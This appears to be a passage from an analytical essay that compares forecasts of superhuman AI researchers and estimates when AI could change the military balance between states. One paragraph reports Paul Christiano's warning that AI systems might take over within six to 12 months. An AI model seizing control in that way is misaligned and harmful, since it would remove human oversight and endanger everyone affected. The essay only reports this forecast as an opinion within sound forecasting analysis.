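Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task would easily meet the institute's definition of AGI, and the AI Futures Project thinks such AI could well exist by the end of 2027, more than 20 years before the institute's median date. The main dispute is over whether AI that does AI research will speed up its own improvement. The institute's panel also answered six months before METR published its study of Anthropic, which changed several people's minds.

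In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50 per cent, and Lifland expected one in about 2030. All of the project's forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down much. They estimate from METR's results that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4 per cent in even their most aggressive model.

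Their different methods put the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. One method linearly extrapolates recent gains in "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running. Another extrapolates from staff estimates of how much more work AI lets them do. But the methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's estimate is also sensitive to how it judges the difficulty of test questions. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), other reasonable assumptions give a speedup of 1.1 to 2.9 times.

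The strongest contrary evidence is AI's performance on ordinary work inside AI companies. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, and those in the *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, are over 100 times longer.

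A hundredfold gap is about seven doublings. If the length of task that AI can do doubled every four months, AI would close the gap in a little over two years. If it doubled every year, this would take nearly seven. Naam thinks the length of task AI can do in real-world use is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest, but staff may give AI harder jobs as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

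The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might be able to take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause, according to thezvi. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and could greatly accelerate weapons research. These are informed opinions, but Christiano's forecast and the AI Futures Project's shouldn't count as independent, because both were reacting to the same METR study.

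### When the military balance might change

Few people have directly forecast when the military balance could change. Two examples are Pimpale's estimate of two to five years from a sufficient AI lead to a disarming strike, and Ding and Dafoe's suggestion of the 2050s.

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which China steals a leading American model in February 2027. By August, White House officials are asking whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless, and they have contingency plans for attacking Chinese data centres. In 2028 superhuman AI directs a rapid build-up of robots and weapons on both sides, and in one of the two endings a treaty halts the arms race in 2029. The scenario therefore allows only about a year between superintelligence and large new forces, less than Pimpale's fastest case.

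Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, described AI 2027 from the start as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median was 2028, and other authors had later dates.

The authors have since graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and judged that events moved at about 65 per cent of its pace. According to an exchange on Second Thoughts, the speedup that AI gave to work at AI companies was only 17 per cent of what the scenario predicted, while the companies' revenue reached 80 per cent of the predicted figure and later passed it. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the White House discussion of August 2027 would happen in November 2028. In November 2026, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. All these grades concern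 AI and the AI industry. The military steps mostly come in 2027 or later, so nobody can grade them yet.

National security leaders are more reluctant to give dates. For *AI and International Security*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior figures, including the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre. None was confident that they could predict the future of AI and security. Danzig thought that AI's effect on armed forces would depend mostly on how well they absorbed it, and compared a military that couldn't do so to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. OpenAI sells AI to the Pentagon and has an interest in what generals think of it, but the paper's main finding is uncertainty, which does not obviously help OpenAI sell its products.

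The paper includes one dated illustration, which is a supposition rather than a forecast. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at today's rate. The last of America's 12 new Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol, but the science would already be 50 years beyond what the submarine's designers might have expected at the end of its service life. The illustration concerns only knowledge, and a navy would still have to build and deploy the sensors.

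In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office brought together about 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five scenarios for 2030 that they discussed. In the mildest, AI stalls, and in the next it stops short of AGI but leaves society vulnerable. In the other three, superintelligence exists, and either several states each control their own, one state controls the only one, or nobody has control.

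The organisers gave no probabilities for the scenarios, which they chose to draw attention to neglected risks. The workshop is therefore evidence that officials considered a military upheaval by 2030 worth preparing for, but not that they expected one. Cass-Beggs and da Mota do advise governments to prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years.

### A combined estimate

The second date can be estimated as T = A + R + P + I, where A is the date when advanced AI arrives, R is the time for research, design and testing, P is the time to produce enough weapons to matter, and I is the time an army needs to learn to use them. For A, the fast version below uses the AI Futures Project's more optimistic date for AI that can do all white-collar work, and the slow version uses the Forecasting Research Institute's median. The three lags, R, P and I, are assumptions. They total two years in the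 fast version, which is Pimpale's minimum, and 12 years in the slow version, which is about how long a major American weapon takes now.

| | Fast | Slow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of advanced AI | End of 2027 | End of 2050 | 23 years |
| Research, design and testing | 6 months | 5 years | 4.5 years |
| Production | 12 months | 3 years | 2 years |
| Integration | 6 months | 4 years | 3.5 years |
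| New forces ready | End of 2029 | End of 2062 | 33 years |

The arrival date affects the answer most, accounting for 23 of the 33 years. If AI arrived at the end of 2027 but the lags were long, the new forces would be ready at the end of 2039.

The result depends on which forecasts a planner takes seriously. The later Metaculus date, October 2032, is less than five years after the end of 2027, while the fast and slow estimates of the lag between advanced AI and its military effect differ by ten years. For anyone who expects advanced AI by the early 2030s, most of the uncertainty is therefore about how long testing, production and adoption by armies will take, which forecasters have studied far less than the arrival date.

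A planner who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive early should still be cautious about expecting an early shift in the military balance, because the lags after arrival would also have to be short. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that advanced AI arrives by the end of 2027 and a 20 per cent chance that all the lags together take two years or less. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 10 per cent.

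Adding the lags may also overstate the delay, because some of the work can overlap. If production and integration happened at the same time in the slow version, the total lag would fall from 12 years to nine. Cyber weapons could be ready sooner because they need no production. If AI arrived at the end of 2027, and a state then needed three months to build its tools and a year to get into its rival's networks, it could be ready by spring 2029.

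These dates show when a state could have its new forces, but the military balance may not change at the same time. If a rival had fielded a counter by then, both countries would have better weapons but might have gained little advantage over each other.

### How earlier forecasts have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, has long argued that AGI may come soon, so he had some reason to like this result, but he also reported that his own forecasts had been too slow.

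Long-range forecasts have mostly moved earlier. In the AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for machines doing every task better than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If researchers had used the evidence well, their revisions should have been about as likely to move the date later as earlier. The sample probably also underrepresents staff at the leading companies, who now publish less.

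One cause of the slow forecasts was a single wrong assumption about how fast algorithms improve. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a review of two earlier models that estimated when AI would have enough computing power to match people. The models were close on spending and chip prices, but assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30 per cent a year, when the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, efficiency would grow less than fourfold at the first rate and more than 240-fold at the second.

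Bold AI predictions by famous people have often been premature. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September, and only one, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's expectation that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its record is little evidence about careful forecasters.

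These results give some reason to trust people who follow AI closely when they forecast its abilities a year or two ahead. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting how AI will change the balance between nuclear powers, because no such forecast has reached its target date. Some might never be possible to check, since a navy that learned to find its rival's submarines would keep that secret.

Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* criticizes estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI because they do not come from any validated model. It limits the objection to extinction and supports forecasting in general. But estimates of when AI would change the military balance have much the same weakness, because the event has no close precedent and forecasters get no feedback on their estimates.

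AI systems might eventually help forecast changes in the military balance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened. Most questions about AI and the military balance are conditional, for example whether China's missile trucks would still be safe in 2032 if the United States reached AGI in 2028.

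Pruet and colleagues argue that the exact arrival date no longer matters much for deciding whether to act, because the debate is now largely between two years and ten, and both are short compared with the time institutions take to change. That holds for major weapons, since an American programme started at the end of 2026 and taking the average 12 years would deliver its first units at the end of 2038. It does not hold for the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast of 2050, which would leave time for two such programmes in succession.
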